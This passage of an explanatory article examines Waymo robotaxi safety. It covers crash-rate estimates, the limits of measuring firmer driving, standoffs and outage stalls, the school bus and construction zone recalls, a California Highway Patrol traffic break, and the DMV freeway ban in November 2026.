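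If the 91% applies to the first 100 million miles and the 95% to all 270 million, and both measure the same kind of crash against the same human rate, then a rough estimate for the later 170 million miles is about 97% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This does not suggest that firmer driving made serious crashes more common, but such crashes are so rare that a few more or fewer would change the estimate considerably.

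### Why nobody knows the effect of assertiveness

None of this evidence isolates the effect of firmer driving. The IIHS data end before the change. Understanding AI reviewed only crashes from the period when people were noticing the change, so its review has no earlier crashes for comparison. Waymo's figures combine miles from before and after the change.

Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. Neither trend can be attributed to the cars' more assertive driving, because much else changed at the same time. Waymo's regular software updates affect many kinds of behaviour, and the company kept adding cities. It also began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway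 rides*.

A better test would compare firmer and more cautious software on the same streets in the same weeks. Waymo could do this because it sometimes installs updates gradually. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing by Waymo, describes an update that took from November 5 to November 17, 2025 to reach every affected car.

But serious crashes are too rare for such a test. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in the period that Understanding AI reviewed, which implies at most 0.78 serious crashes per million miles. To detect a 20% increase by the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% level), Waymo would need to drive at least 550 million miles with each version of the software, the more cautious and the firmer, which is about twice as far as its whole fleet had driven by June 2026.

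Waymo could instead count how often its cars make somebody else brake, using the threshold in the German intersection rule that Maierhofer and colleagues formalised. Researchers could also repeat the comparison of cut-ins with new recordings. If drivers had been exploiting how readily the cars yielded, they should now leave larger gaps when they cut in.

### Standoffs and stalls

Crash statistics also leave out cars that block the road without crashing. An opinion piece in Streetsblog criticizes the IIHS study for this omission and notes that in July 2026, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers.

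Miami New Times describes a 21-second video of two Waymos facing each other at an intersection in Miami Beach. Both were trying to turn, but neither moved, and traffic built up behind one of them. After several seconds, one turned right and bystanders cheered.

The standoff in the video resembles the stalls between Morales and Ferreri's small vehicles, but we can't tell from the video what either Waymo was waiting for. Waymo operates both cars, so it could resolve such ties by radio communication between them, as in the priority protocols that have liveness proofs.

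Other blockages are not about who goes first. In April 2024, six Waymos got stuck on a San Francisco freeway ramp. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that one had pulled over in an area closed off by cones, and other Waymos and human drivers followed it in. The first car's only other route was the freeway, which Waymo used only with a human driver at the time. People got out and moved cones to let traffic through, and Waymo's staff cleared the lanes within 30 minutes.

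In Miami, a Waymo reached the edge of its service area and stopped diagonally across a ramp for 45 minutes until a tow truck removed it. A more assertive car would also have been stuck, because it would have had no permitted route even if other drivers had yielded.

A much larger stall followed a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco that knocked out many traffic lights. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists the robotaxis that shut down during the outage among Waymo's software problems. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But some cars first sent requests for remote staff to confirm that they could go. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

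Suppose ten employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If cars send 15 requests a minute, there is little delay. If an outage raises the rate to 25, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one waits five minutes for an answer.

Waymo's cars shared the same software and remote staff, so one unusual event could stop many of them at once, whereas a human driver who hesitates at a dark traffic light delays only one queue of traffic. Waymo said it would give the software more information about power cuts so that the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. This assertiveness is useful as long as the cars still take turns with other drivers.

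### Moving off when the car should wait

Waymo has also had to correct software that moved a car when it should have stayed still. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it too early.

According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the company had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. In some encounters, the software then determined that the waiting Waymo was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, so the Waymo moved off.

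The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It updated the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took precedence over staying stopped for the bus. The filing doesn't mention the effort to make the cars more assertive, but the error followed a similar logic, since the software put keeping out of others' way ahead of a stop the law required.

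In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

Freeway construction zones caused a similar problem. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars may enter such zones because the software fails to recognise them or gives too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on June 25.

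### The police traffic break

On November 6, 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police call this a traffic break. Patrol cars typically turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which leaves an empty stretch of road ahead.

In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a video in which a driverless Waymo edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates. An officer then swerves to block the gap, and the Waymo moves back into line with the other traffic. The highway patrol said that several officers had used their cars to block the robotaxi, and that the agency had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

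Edging towards a gap to see whether others will make room is useful at a four-way stop or in a traffic jam, but here the officers were deliberately keeping all traffic out of the gap. The video can't show whether the software failed to recognise the traffic break or recognised it and misjudged what to do. Either way, its caution about hitting the patrol cars didn't remove the danger to people who might be working beyond them on a road they believed was closed.

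The day before, three Waymos had entered a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The DMV cited both incidents when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, but kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymos had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times since October 1. Three of those incidents happened on November 9, three days after the company had limited its freeway driving to reduce the risk. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions the incidents alongside earlier reports that Waymo had made its cars more aggressive. No one has shown that the two are connected, and Waymo's explanation in June was about recognising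 construction zones and ranking hazards, not how assertively the cars drive around others.

On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy at the end of the month. The other covers intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic. Waymo filed it after a collision in which one of its cars had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished installing the update for this second recall on November 6, the day of the traffic break.

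The freeway ban was still in force in late November. To get it lifted, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.
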